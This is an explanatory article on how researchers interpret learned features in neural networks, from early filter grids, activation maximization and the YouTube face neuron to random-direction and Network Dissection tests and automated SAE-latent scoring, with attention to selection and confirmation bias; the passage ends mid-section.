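# Hand-picked features and automated interpretability scores: which biases automation removes and which it keeps

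## What is being judged when a feature is called interpretable?

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that studies which inputs the internal parts of a trained neural network respond to and what those parts contribute to the output. Training produces the parts, and nobody specifies their purposes in advance, so a researcher has to watch how a part behaves and propose a meaning for it, such as "this one responds to dog faces". Before 2015, people made these proposals by eye, from pictures of a network's filters and the images that activated a part most, and they often published parts they had picked themselves. Today one language model can propose meanings for thousands or millions of parts, and another can score the proposals. This removes people from several steps where their preferences could distort the result. Whether it also removes the distortions depends on what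 someone is judging at each step when they say that a part has a meaning.

### From neurons to latents

A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers, each made up of many units. A unit is a single neuron or, in an image network, a convolutional filter, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the image. The unit multiplies its inputs by its learned weights, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input, and people say the unit "fires" when its activation is high. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each of its units has an activation on every token.

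The habit of asking what a single unit stands for comes from neuroscience. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) cite Hubel and Wiesel, who in the 1950s showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a certain angle. To study a unit in an artificial network, researchers run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, and keep the ones at the top. These top-activating examples are often shown in a grid of nine images.

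Many units respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which training pushes a network to represent more properties than it has neurons. Each property ends up as a direction, a particular combination of activations across many neurons. The directions overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few properties are present at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with a single meaning can occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones.

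Neurons may mix meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A correctly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Because this loss is lower, training favours the neuron with two meanings.

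Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken's group at the AI company Anthropic both proposed the same way of pulling the directions apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few components at a time. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the list of activations in one layer. The encoder half of the SAE computes a value for each component $i$,

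$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i,$$

where ReLU is the operation that turns negative numbers into zero, and the decoder half rebuilds the original as a weighted sum of directions,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_e$, the offsets $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$, and the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ to reduce the reconstruction error. A penalty on the sum of the $f_i$ drives most of them to zero. There are usually far more components than neurons. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 components for 512 neurons.

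Each component is a latent, with its own activation on every token. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that researchers often prefer the word "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings. "Feature" is still the loose general term for any unit, latent or direction whose meaning someone is trying to judge. SAEs are still in everyday use. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) relies on GemmaScope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools.

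*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent that fires in phrases like "will return to about its", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". A person might name it "going back". The language model used to explain it gave a broader description, covering verbs and prepositions of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. These three phrases fit both descriptions, so they are not enough to tell which is right.

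### Four decisions behind a name

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into breaking it into components, describing the components and validating the descriptions. For anyone tracking bias it is more useful to list the points at which somebody has to choose. Behind every statement of the form "this feature means X" there are four:

1. which units or latents to examine,
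2. which inputs to show for each of them,
3. who names the common theme,
4. what test the name has to pass.

The choice of inputs matters more than it may seem, because the top nine depend on the dataset they are drawn from. Nguyen and colleagues add that the nine may reflect only one of several kinds of input that excite the unit. They mention a face unit that responds to both human and lion faces. If human faces fill the top nine, the lions never appear. Photographs also contain more than one thing, so when a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, it is unclear whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

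Whoever names the theme has to resolve such ambiguities using concepts they already have. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people may project familiar ideas onto a network that sorts its inputs in an unfamiliar way. The test is supposed to catch this, but it may be only a second look at the same grid. A more demanding test checks whether the name yields correct predictions on fresh inputs. Sharkey and colleagues treat any description as a hypothesis until it has been validated, and they complain that researchers in the field have commonly reported hypotheses as conclusions.

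### Two ways to go wrong

*Selection bias*, an entry in the health research reference Catalog of Bias, defines the term as a systematic difference between the people in a study and the population of interest, which leads to a systematic error in the result. It gives the example of a door-to-door survey of a US county that found 31 people with Parkinson's disease. Thirteen of them had never seen a doctor about it, so a count from medical records would have missed over 40%. The units in a published figure are like the patients in the records because something brought them to attention, often the same tidiness that the figure displays.

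Selection bias can enter whenever someone samples units, inputs or test items. Selecting a sample does no harm by itself, and the error lies in generalising from it to the whole. Bricken and colleagues, for example, say they cherry-picked the latents they analyse in most detail because these were easier to analyse, and a reader who knows this will not take them for typical. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) identifies two such generalisations that pictures of single neurons encourage, from the picture to the neuron's behaviour in general and from that neuron to the network.

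*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand, usually without noticing. The review describes a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which the experimenter presents the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind them. People typically guess "successive even numbers" and test the guess by proposing more successive even numbers. If the real rule is "any numbers increasing in size", the experimenter says yes every time, and people don't discover their mistake because they never propose a triplet that their guess forbids.

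An observation $D$ supports a hypothesis $H$ only to the extent that the ratio $p(D\mid H)/p(D\mid \text{not } H)$ is greater than 1, but people tend to consider only the numerator. A grid of nine dog pictures is very likely if a unit detects dogs, but it is also fairly likely if the unit detects fur, snouts, or lawns. The grid seems like strong evidence for "dogs" to people who haven't considered these alternatives.

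Confirmation bias most obviously enters when researchers name a feature and test that name. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which viewers see what they already had in mind. The bias can also affect earlier choices, as when a researcher with a theory keeps looking until a unit fits it, or drops the one odd image from the grid as noise. It is useful to separate selection bias from confirmation bias because they need different remedies. Drawing units at random addresses selection among units but doesn't make the person naming them less suggestible. Nickerson also finds that people tend to test positive cases even when they have no stake in the hypothesis, so the habit doesn't require a motive. Any person or program that tests only cases that fit the description has the same blind spot.

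### Three claims under one word

When someone calls a feature interpretable, they may mean that the examples it fires on look alike, that its description predicts where it fires, or that the network uses it as described. People easily confuse these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

Whether a handful of inputs resemble each other depends on those inputs and on the person looking at them. That person can see the resemblance at a glance, but it gives no information about any other input.

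Prediction is much stronger. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, state it exactly. Let $E$ be the description, $[\![E]\!]$ the set of texts it covers, and $a(q)$ the neuron's activation on a text $q$. The description is right, relative to a set of test texts, if for every $q$ in the set

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!].$$

The description "years between 2000 and 2003" is wrong if the neuron does not fire on "2001" or if it fires on "pizza". A grid of top-activating examples cannot reveal the first error, because it contains only inputs on which the neuron fired.

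Real features tend to satisfy the condition partly. Bricken and colleagues examine a latent they interpret as "Arabic script". Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% among the latent's strong activations and 25% among its weakest. The latent also misses some Arabic, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead. So whether the latent "means Arabic script" depends on how much the weak activations count and how many misses are acceptable. Most automated scores in use today measure some version of prediction, such as how well a language model can guess activations from a description.

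Saying that a network uses a feature is a claim about cause and effect, which observing when the feature fires cannot establish. Huang and colleagues separate information that a network merely encodes from information it uses, and they test for use by intervention. To test whether a neuron carries the year, for example, one can give a model the prompt "The year after Y is" and replace the neuron's activation with the value it had when the prompt contained a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. Testing for use is especially important for SAEs because, as Bricken and colleagues note, an SAE learns from activations alone, so its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the text that don't affect what the network does. They therefore set the Arabic-script latent to zero and found that the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse.

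A feature can also be interpretable by its effect on the model's output but not by the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues report a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they found no simple description of the inputs that activate it.

### One imaginary feature, named twice

Suppose a language model contains a latent for things coming to a standstill, but nobody studying the model knows what the latent represents, when it fires or how it affects the output. The latent fires most strongly on "frozen" and "froze", less on "stalled" and "gridlock", and not at all on "snow" or "cold". When it fires, the model becomes more likely to produce "until" and "resume".

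Suppose a researcher is looking through a few hundred latents, each shown with a grid of nine text excerpts. She picks one because its grid is so clean. The excerpts come from a dataset with many recipes and weather reports, and the highlighted word is always "frozen" or "froze", describing a lake, some peas or the pipes in a farmhouse. She describes the latent as "cold and ice" and checks this by typing in "frozen ground" and "the pond froze". The latent fires both times, and she puts it in a figure beside five others with equally clean grids. Her examples do look alike, but her description makes wrong predictions. The latent would not have fired on "heavy snow", which the description covers, and it would have fired on "the talks stalled", which the description doesn't cover. She missed both errors because she tested the description only on phrases where it happens to hold.

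A pipeline includes the same latent without anyone picking it out, because it takes every latent that fires often enough in a sample of text, including the untidy neighbours that the researcher skipped. Someone still chooses the layer, the SAE, the text sample and the minimum firing rate. For each latent, the pipeline collects excerpts with the active tokens marked, perhaps 40 of 32 tokens each, as in the set-up of Paulo and colleagues. A setting determines whether these come only from the top of the activation range, where they are all about lakes and peas, or from the whole range, which also includes a few about stalled talks.

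A language model, the explainer, reads the excerpts and writes "words related to freezing and cold". This is close to what the researcher wrote, and for a similar reason, since it is the most obvious phrase for a page of frozen lakes. A second model, the scorer, gets this description and a batch of new texts, some that activate the latent and some drawn at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The random texts are about subjects like kindergartens and baritones, and hardly any mention snow, so the scorer can easily rule them out using the description. If the activating texts again come from the top of the range, the score is high. The score would have been lower if the batch had included snowfall reports and deadlocked negotiations, but someone would have had to think of including them. Neither the researcher nor the pipeline has changed the latent's value to see what the model writes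 next, so both miss "until" and "resume".

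## How did researchers before 2015 show what a learned feature had picked up?

In the first layer of an image network, a unit has one weight for each pixel in the patch it covers, so a researcher can print the weights as a small picture. Light areas show positive weights, dark areas show negative ones and mid-grey shows zero. The unit applies these weights directly to the image's pixels, so the picture shows nearly everything it responds to. For example, a light bar beside a dark one shows that the unit responds to an edge at that position and angle.

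Units in deeper layers take their input from other units, so their weights can't be displayed as a picture the way a first-layer filter's can. Researchers found several substitutes, but each required them to make more choices than displaying a first-layer filter did.

### Grids of filters

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to know why simple cells, a type of neuron in the visual cortex of mammals, respond to short edges at particular angles. They modelled an image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$ and had a computer learn the patterns by minimizing

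$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The training objective has two terms. The first is the reconstruction error, and the second, with a function such as $S(u)=\log(1+u^2)$, penalizes activity spread over many of the coefficients $a_i$. Sparse autoencoders also balance reconstruction against sparsity. The training data were patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of scenery in the American Northwest. Most of the 192 learned patterns were small, oriented edges at various scales, much like the patterns that simple cells respond to most strongly.

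A grid of a whole layer leaves little room for choosing units, because readers would see any untidy filter. Researchers still decide how to draw the grid, though. Olshausen and Field's caption explains that they stretched the contrast of each pattern to fill the grey scale, so a reader can't tell strong patterns from weak ones. But they also used measurements to compare their patterns with simple cells. The patterns responded to a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide on average, against about 1.5 in simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2. They also ran the method on artificial images assembled from known components, and it recovered those components. Photographs don't allow this check, because nobody knows what the right components are.

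Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, took the filter grid one layer further. A deep belief network is a stack of layers that learn one after another, each modelling the activations of the layer below. They printed all 400 first-layer filters, which again looked like edges, and all 200 second-layer ones. To draw a second-layer unit, they added up the first-layer filters $\mathbf{w}_k$ in proportion to the unit's weights $v_k$ on them:

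$$\text{picture}=\sum_k v_k\,\mathbf{w}_k .$$

The researchers put the few first-layer filters most strongly connected to each unit beside that unit's sum. They saw contours, corners and junctions in these pictures.

The sum is a less reliable guide than a first-layer filter. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, point out that nobody knows how many first-layer filters to include, and that a sum of only the strongest can mislead because it ignores all the others. When they used the method themselves they included 100 and described that number as "subjective". The sum also skips the nonlinear step between the layers. For a second-layer unit with activation $h=\sum_k v_k s_k$, where $s_k=\text{sigmoid}(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x})$ squeezes the response of filter $k$ into the range from 0 to 1, the change to the image $\mathbf{x}$ that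 raises $h$ fastest is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial \mathbf{x}}=\sum_k v_k\,s_k(1-s_k)\,\mathbf{w}_k .$$

This points in roughly the same direction as the picture when no first-layer unit is near 0 or 1. If a unit is near either limit, its factor $s_k(1-s_k)$ is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the true sum but still appears in the picture at full strength.

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng checked the label "corners" without relying on the drawings. They showed their network pairs of lines that met at different angles, the same stimuli Ito and Komatsu had used when recording from neurons in V2, a visual area of the macaque cortex. Of the second-layer units, 17% responded most to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the macaque neurons and 2% of the units in a network trained without the sparsity penalty. The researchers stated their rule for excluding units that responded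 most to blurry random patterns from this comparison, but not how they chose the four response profiles they printed as "fairly typical".

### Searching for the input a unit prefers

Collecting a unit's top-activating images works at any depth and needs no assumptions about the layers in between. It still leaves unclear which part of an image drives the unit, and Erhan and colleagues add that someone has to decide how many images to keep. They proposed dropping the dataset and computing the best input directly. If $h_{ij}(\theta,\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, with the trained weights $\theta$ held fixed, the problem is to find

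$$\mathbf{x}^*=\underset{\mathbf{x}\ \text{s.t.}\ \lVert \mathbf{x}\rVert=\rho}{\arg\max}\; h_{ij}(\theta,\mathbf{x}).$$

They called this activation maximization. The condition $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert=\rho$ fixes the strength of the image. Without it, making the image more intense could keep raising the activation. For a first-layer unit with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the solution is $\rho\,\mathbf{w}/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, which is the filter itself, so the method extends the filter grid to deeper layers.

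For those layers the computer has to search. It starts from random pixels, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, rescales the image to strength $\rho$ and repeats until the activation stops growing. Erhan and colleagues set $\rho$ to the average strength of the images in the dataset. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation. Such a search can get stuck on a local peak, but to their surprise most starting points led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to all the other units, and the one that responded strongly was mostly the intended unit.

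Both checks test whether the search found something stable and specific to the unit, but they don't help decide what to call it. For units in the second layer of a network trained on handwritten digits, Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximization with the weighted sum of filters and with the average of images the network generated while the unit was held on. The averages nearly always looked like whole digits. Activation maximization gave the sharpest patterns, and the weighted sums seemed to show only parts of them. So a person might name the same unit "three" or "upper curve" depending on which picture they saw. Erhan and colleagues preferred activation maximization because its results seemed "more interesting", but acknowledged having no objective measure for comparing the methods.

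They also acknowledged how much a grid can mislead. The first-layer filters of one of their networks looked so unlike the usual edges that they might have dismissed the whole model, and they changed their minds only after seeing pictures of the deeper layers. They wrote that "appearances can be deceiving", but their second judgment also relied on how the pictures looked.

The agreement between starting points did not last as the images grew. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels instead of 12 by 12, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. Nguyen and colleagues report a worse problem in large image classifiers, where an unrestricted search often produces what looks like noise but activates the unit strongly. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty $R(\mathbf{x})$ for images that look unnatural:

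$$\mathbf{x}^*=\underset{\mathbf{x}}{\arg\max}\,\big(a(\mathbf{x})-R(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

The penalty may discourage extreme pixel values or sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Researchers add it to make the pictures easier to recognize, but it also partly determines what the pictures look like. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a unit for bell peppers. Under some penalties, the search produces scattered pieces of shiny green skin, while methods with stronger built-in assumptions about what photographs look like produce a more coherent pepper. We cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the network had learned the shape of a whole pepper or only the look of its skin.

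### Object parts

Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) made one of the period's strongest claims about what deeper layers learn. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, they wrote that the first layer of their network learned edge detectors, the second learned object parts and the third learned objects. The network was a deep belief network with convolutional filters, so it could handle full-sized images.

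The training set-up matters for judging the claim. The first layer learned from photographs of natural scenes. The researchers then trained a second layer with 40 filters and a third with 24 on a single category of Caltech-101, a collection of photographs sorted into 101 kinds of object. One network's upper layers therefore learned only from faces, another's only from cars, and so on, with at most 100 training images each. The images were "unlabeled" in the sense that nobody had marked where the object or its parts were, but someone had already sorted them by category.

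The evidence that the second layer had learned parts is a figure showing the filters for faces, cars, elephants and chairs, with a fifth column for a network trained on a mixture of categories. The caption refers to "the second layer bases" and "the third layer bases", which suggests that the figure shows complete layers. But it gives no rule for including or leaving out filters and, unlike the captions of the 2008 paper, no count. Selection among categories is easier to see, because Lee and colleagues write that the method also succeeded on most of the other Caltech-101 categories but don't show those filters or name the categories on which it failed.

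The researchers tested how well each single feature in the networks trained on faces, motorbikes and cars separated its category from the other two. Suppose we sort all the test images by how strongly they activate a face feature, strongest first, and read down the list. Precision is the share of the images read so far that are faces, and recall is the share of all the faces found so far. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 if every face comes before every other image. A feature unrelated to faces would score close to the share of faces in the test set, or about 0.33 if the three categories were equally common.

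| Mean area under the precision-recall curve | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second layer | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third layer | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

These are averages over features, so they do not depend on a few good filters. To summarize a feature's activation over an image, the researchers chose the settings that gave the most information about the category. This favours high scores, but it could hardly explain a rise from 0.39 to 0.95.

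The numbers, though, measure how specific a filter is to a category. A second-layer filter that responds to the corner of an eye would score well by ranking face photographs above motorbikes, but so would one that responds to a kind of wallpaper behind many of the sitters, which is not part of a face. A score of 0.86 is therefore about as likely whether the filters detect parts or anything else common in face photographs and rare in the other two folders. To test the name "object part", someone would have to mark the eyes, noses and wheels in the test images and check whether a filter fires on them. Lee and colleagues report no such test, so the name is based on looking at the pictures.

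The same is true of their measurement on the network trained on faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes together. For each feature, they took the cases where it was strongly active and calculated how uncertain the category $c$ still was:

$$H=-\sum_c p(c\mid \text{active})\,\log_2 p(c\mid \text{active}).$$

With four equally common categories, this value is 2 bits if the activation gives no information about the category, and 0 if the feature is active for only one of them. The values fell from layer to layer. This is stronger evidence of increasing specificity in the upper layers than the single-category results, because nobody had sorted the training images beforehand, but $c$ still stands for a kind of object.

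In one experiment that did concern parts, the researchers blacked out the left half of face photographs that the network had not seen in training, then let the third layer, which had detected a face, influence the second. With this influence, the second layer filled in some of what was missing. In a control run, where information flowed only upwards, it responded little on the dark side. The difference would be hard to explain if the filters had nothing to do with the layout of a face. But the researchers judged the improvement from pictures, which the paper describes as "selected examples", and gave no score.

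Lee and colleagues also used features learned from natural scenes to classify the objects in Caltech-101. With 15 training images per category, a classifier was right 53.2% of the time using the first layer and 57.7% using the first two. This shows that the second layer as a whole carries useful information, but not what its individual filters mean.

### The face neuron

Three years later, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) objected in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* that the Caltech faces were aligned, homogeneous and drawn from one selected category, which amounted to a degree of supervision. They trained their own network on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. They ran a face detector on a sample of small patches from these frames, and it found faces in fewer than 3%. They called the network a sparse autoencoder,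 but its components are units rather than latents because it learned to rebuild images, not another model's activations.

They also reversed the usual order of work. Instead of looking at a neuron and finding a name for it, they began with the name "face" and searched for a neuron that fitted. The test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces from one collection and the rest were random images from another, ImageNet. For each neuron they placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, treated every image above the threshold as a face, and recorded the accuracy at the best threshold. The figure they reported was the highest of all:

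$$\max_{i}\;\max_{t\in T_i}\;\text{accuracy}(i,t),$$

where $i$ runs over the neurons and $T_i$ is the set of 20 thresholds for neuron $i$. This came to 81.7%. Always answering "no face" gives 64.8%, because that is the share of images without one. The best neuron therefore made about 6,800 errors, roughly half as many as the constant answer.

Both maxima use the test set, so there was no fresh data to check the winning neuron. Normally this inflates a score, because the winner is partly the luckiest candidate. Here the large number of images limits the inflation. With 37,000 images, chance typically shifts a given neuron's accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to produce a 17-point lead. Selecting the best neuron matters more for how to interpret the score, which describes only that neuron in a very large network. Le and colleagues do not report how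 the others did.

A large enough pool of candidates may contain a fairly good face detector even if none of them has learned anything about faces. The paper's controls give an idea of how good that detector could be, because the researchers picked the best candidate from each pool in the same way.

| Best accuracy on the test set | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
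| Best neuron, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best first-layer neuron | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

Before training, when its weights are random, the same network's best neuron does only 2.2 points better on faces than always giving the same answer. The architecture and the search among neurons therefore cannot explain the result by themselves.

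The linear filters are a tougher comparison. Le and colleagues took 100,000 random patches from the training images, measured how similar each patch was to every test image, and again kept the best patch at the best of 20 thresholds. That single patch of a video frame reached 74%, so searching through patches was enough to get more than half of the face neuron's lead over the constant answer. The trained network added the remaining 7.7 points. On bodies and cats, the best patch did much worse, and the trained network beat it by 8.7 and 6.8 points.

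As a further control, the researchers removed every training image in which an automatic face detector found a face, and retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy dropped to 72.5%, slightly below the best linear filter's. The neuron's advantage therefore depended on the faces in the training data, or at least on things that appear along with them, such as hair and shoulders. Removing the faces should have made little difference if the neuron had picked up some general property of photographs that happens to separate the two halves of the test set.

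The paper also has a figure showing the 48 test images that most activated the best neuron, beside the result of activation maximization. Le and colleagues write that these confirm that the neuron "indeed learns the concept of faces". But 48 images are about 0.13% of the test set, and a neuron that is wrong on 18% of images can still have only faces among its top activations. The paper's histograms of the neuron's activation on faces and on other images cover the whole range, so they give a much better idea of how well it separates them. The top images for the body neuron show how much such figures depend on the dataset. They are all black and white because the test set for bodies contained no colour images.

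To test how changes in position, size and viewing angle affected the face neuron's response, the researchers shifted and scaled ten face images and used ten more faces rotating in three dimensions. The average response was fairly robust to these changes. The researchers do not explain how they chose the faces.

The researchers also chose the concepts. They tried cats and bodies because both are common on YouTube, and they report success with each. The paper mentions no concept for which the search failed, so a reader cannot tell whether faces, cats and bodies were the only ones tried. Choosing a concept first prevents anyone from adjusting the name to fit the pictures afterwards, but another name might still fit the neuron better. The paper gives only overall accuracy and doesn't show which other images were misclassified as faces, which would have been the best clue to a different name.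 None of the controls compares the best neuron with random mixtures of trained neurons, a comparison that other researchers soon made.

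## Did the early interpretations survive later tests?

Later tests partly supported the early interpretations. Single units do match things that people have names for, more often than arbitrary mixtures of units do. But a unit whose top-activating images all show one kind of object may fail to activate on most images of that object, or may activate on thousands of images of something else. Researchers had to measure units over whole datasets, not just look at the top-activating images, to find this out.

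### Random mixtures of units

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) compared single units with random mixtures of units from the same trained layer. Dumitru Erhan, a coauthor, had helped introduce activation maximization in 2009.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations in one layer for an image $x$, and $\mathcal{I}$ a set of images that the network did not see in training. To find the top-activating image for unit $i$, one solves

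$$x'=\underset{x\in\mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\;\langle\phi(x),e_i\rangle ,$$

where $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so the product simply picks out the activation of unit $i$. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a list of random numbers $v$:

$$x'=\underset{x\in\mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\;\langle\phi(x),v\rangle .$$

Researchers ranked images by the activation of a single unit, and also by a random weighted sum of all the units in the layer. If each unit had its own meaning and mixtures had none, the random sums should bring together unrelated images. The researchers tried both rankings on a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. In both networks, the top images for random sums seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. The researchers concluded that the meaning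 lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual units.

If arbitrary directions produce grids with a clear theme as often as units do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and such a grid is no evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own. The theme may still be real, but one could find such themes almost anywhere in the layer.

There is a likely reason why random directions look coherent. For any two images $x$ and $y$,

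$$\lvert\langle\phi(x),v\rangle-\langle\phi(y),v\rangle\rvert\;\le\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert ,$$

so images with similar activations get similar scores in every direction. A trained classifier tends to give similar activations to images of the same kind. Whichever image comes first in the ranking, others like it will probably be close behind.

The evidence that random directions are *equally* coherent was thin, though. For MNIST, the paper shows four rows of about ten digits for single units and four for random directions. The researchers wrote the captions themselves, and some are broad, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". Several rows of both types are mostly 2s, which is unsurprising because MNIST has only ten kinds of image. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the units and directions, how many they looked at or how many had no visible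 theme, and it reports no independent raters. Drawing $v$ at random does not prevent selection bias if someone draws many directions and prints the best four. The researchers knew about this problem, because they described the examples in another figure, which shows images altered to fool AlexNet, as "strictly randomly chosen".

### Rotating a layer

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the visual comparison with a count. The researchers combined several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The researchers could then check how well each unit marked the pixels of each concept.

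For unit $k$, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. They enlarged the unit's map of activations to the size of the image $x$ and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. They compared this with $L_c(x)$, the region labelled with concept $c$, by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x \lvert M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)\rvert}{\sum_x \lvert M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)\rvert}.$$

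The IoU is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. If several concepts passed, they kept the one with the highest IoU.

This is a lenient standard. If a concept covers the same total area as a unit's active regions, an IoU of 0.04 requires only about 8% of the active area to fall on the concept. That is well above chance for anything that covers a small part of the images, but far below what most people would expect of a detector. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, and their main experiment also depends on a comparison.

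They took the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, after training the network on photographs sorted by type of scene, and multiplied their activations $f(x)$ by a random rotation matrix $Q$. Each of the 256 new directions is a mixture of all the old units. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose $Q^{\mathsf T}$ reverses it. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, then

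$$g\big(Q^{\mathsf T}Qf(x)\big)=g\big(f(x)\big),$$

so a network with rotated activations can classify images exactly as before. If single units were no more interpretable than random mixtures, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the original. It matched 80% fewer. Partial rotations gave intermediate results, with the count falling as the rotation grew.

In a longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The count fell sharply in both. They also retrained the later layers of a scene network with and without the rotation, and accuracy was nearly the same (51.7% and 51.9%). The network could use the rotated activations about as well, even though far fewer of them corresponded to a labelled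 concept.

The 80% refers to distinct concepts, not directions. If many rotated directions matched the same few concepts, the count would fall even if every direction passed the threshold, which could explain part of the drop. Bau and colleagues also acknowledge that a unit can't score well for a concept missing from their labels. For example, Szegedy and colleagues described one random direction as sensitive to a "lower left loop", a concept that Broden doesn't include. But Bau and colleagues used the same labels before and after the rotation, so missing labels alone would not obviously favour the original units.

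The two results conflict less than they first appear to. In one example from the longer paper, the top image patches for a rotated direction look like a very consistent set of heads, but over the whole dataset the direction's IoU for "head" is lower than that of the best single unit. Someone who looked only at the patches would not see this difference. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in *Distill*, reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units. The random directions it shows were "hand-picked for interpretability", so readers cannot use the pictures to estimate how often random directions seem interpretable.

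### Sixty images and a name

The rotation experiment shows that units are unusual directions, but not that the names people give them are right. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had proposed a way to collect names and measure how well they fit. The researchers studied two convolutional neural networks (CNNs) with the same architecture, one trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene and the other 1,000 kinds of object.

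For each unit, they selected the 60 images that activated it most. They covered small patches of each image, in about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much the activation changed. They then showed crowd workers only the part of each image that mattered to the unit. This helps with the problem of the bird on the branch, because workers see only the bird if only the bird drives the unit. A worker named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. The unit's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit the theme.

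Zhou and colleagues counted the types of theme in each layer using only units with a precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer. Later researchers treated this cut-off as the definition of an object detector, so a unit counts as one if at least 46 out of 60 images match.

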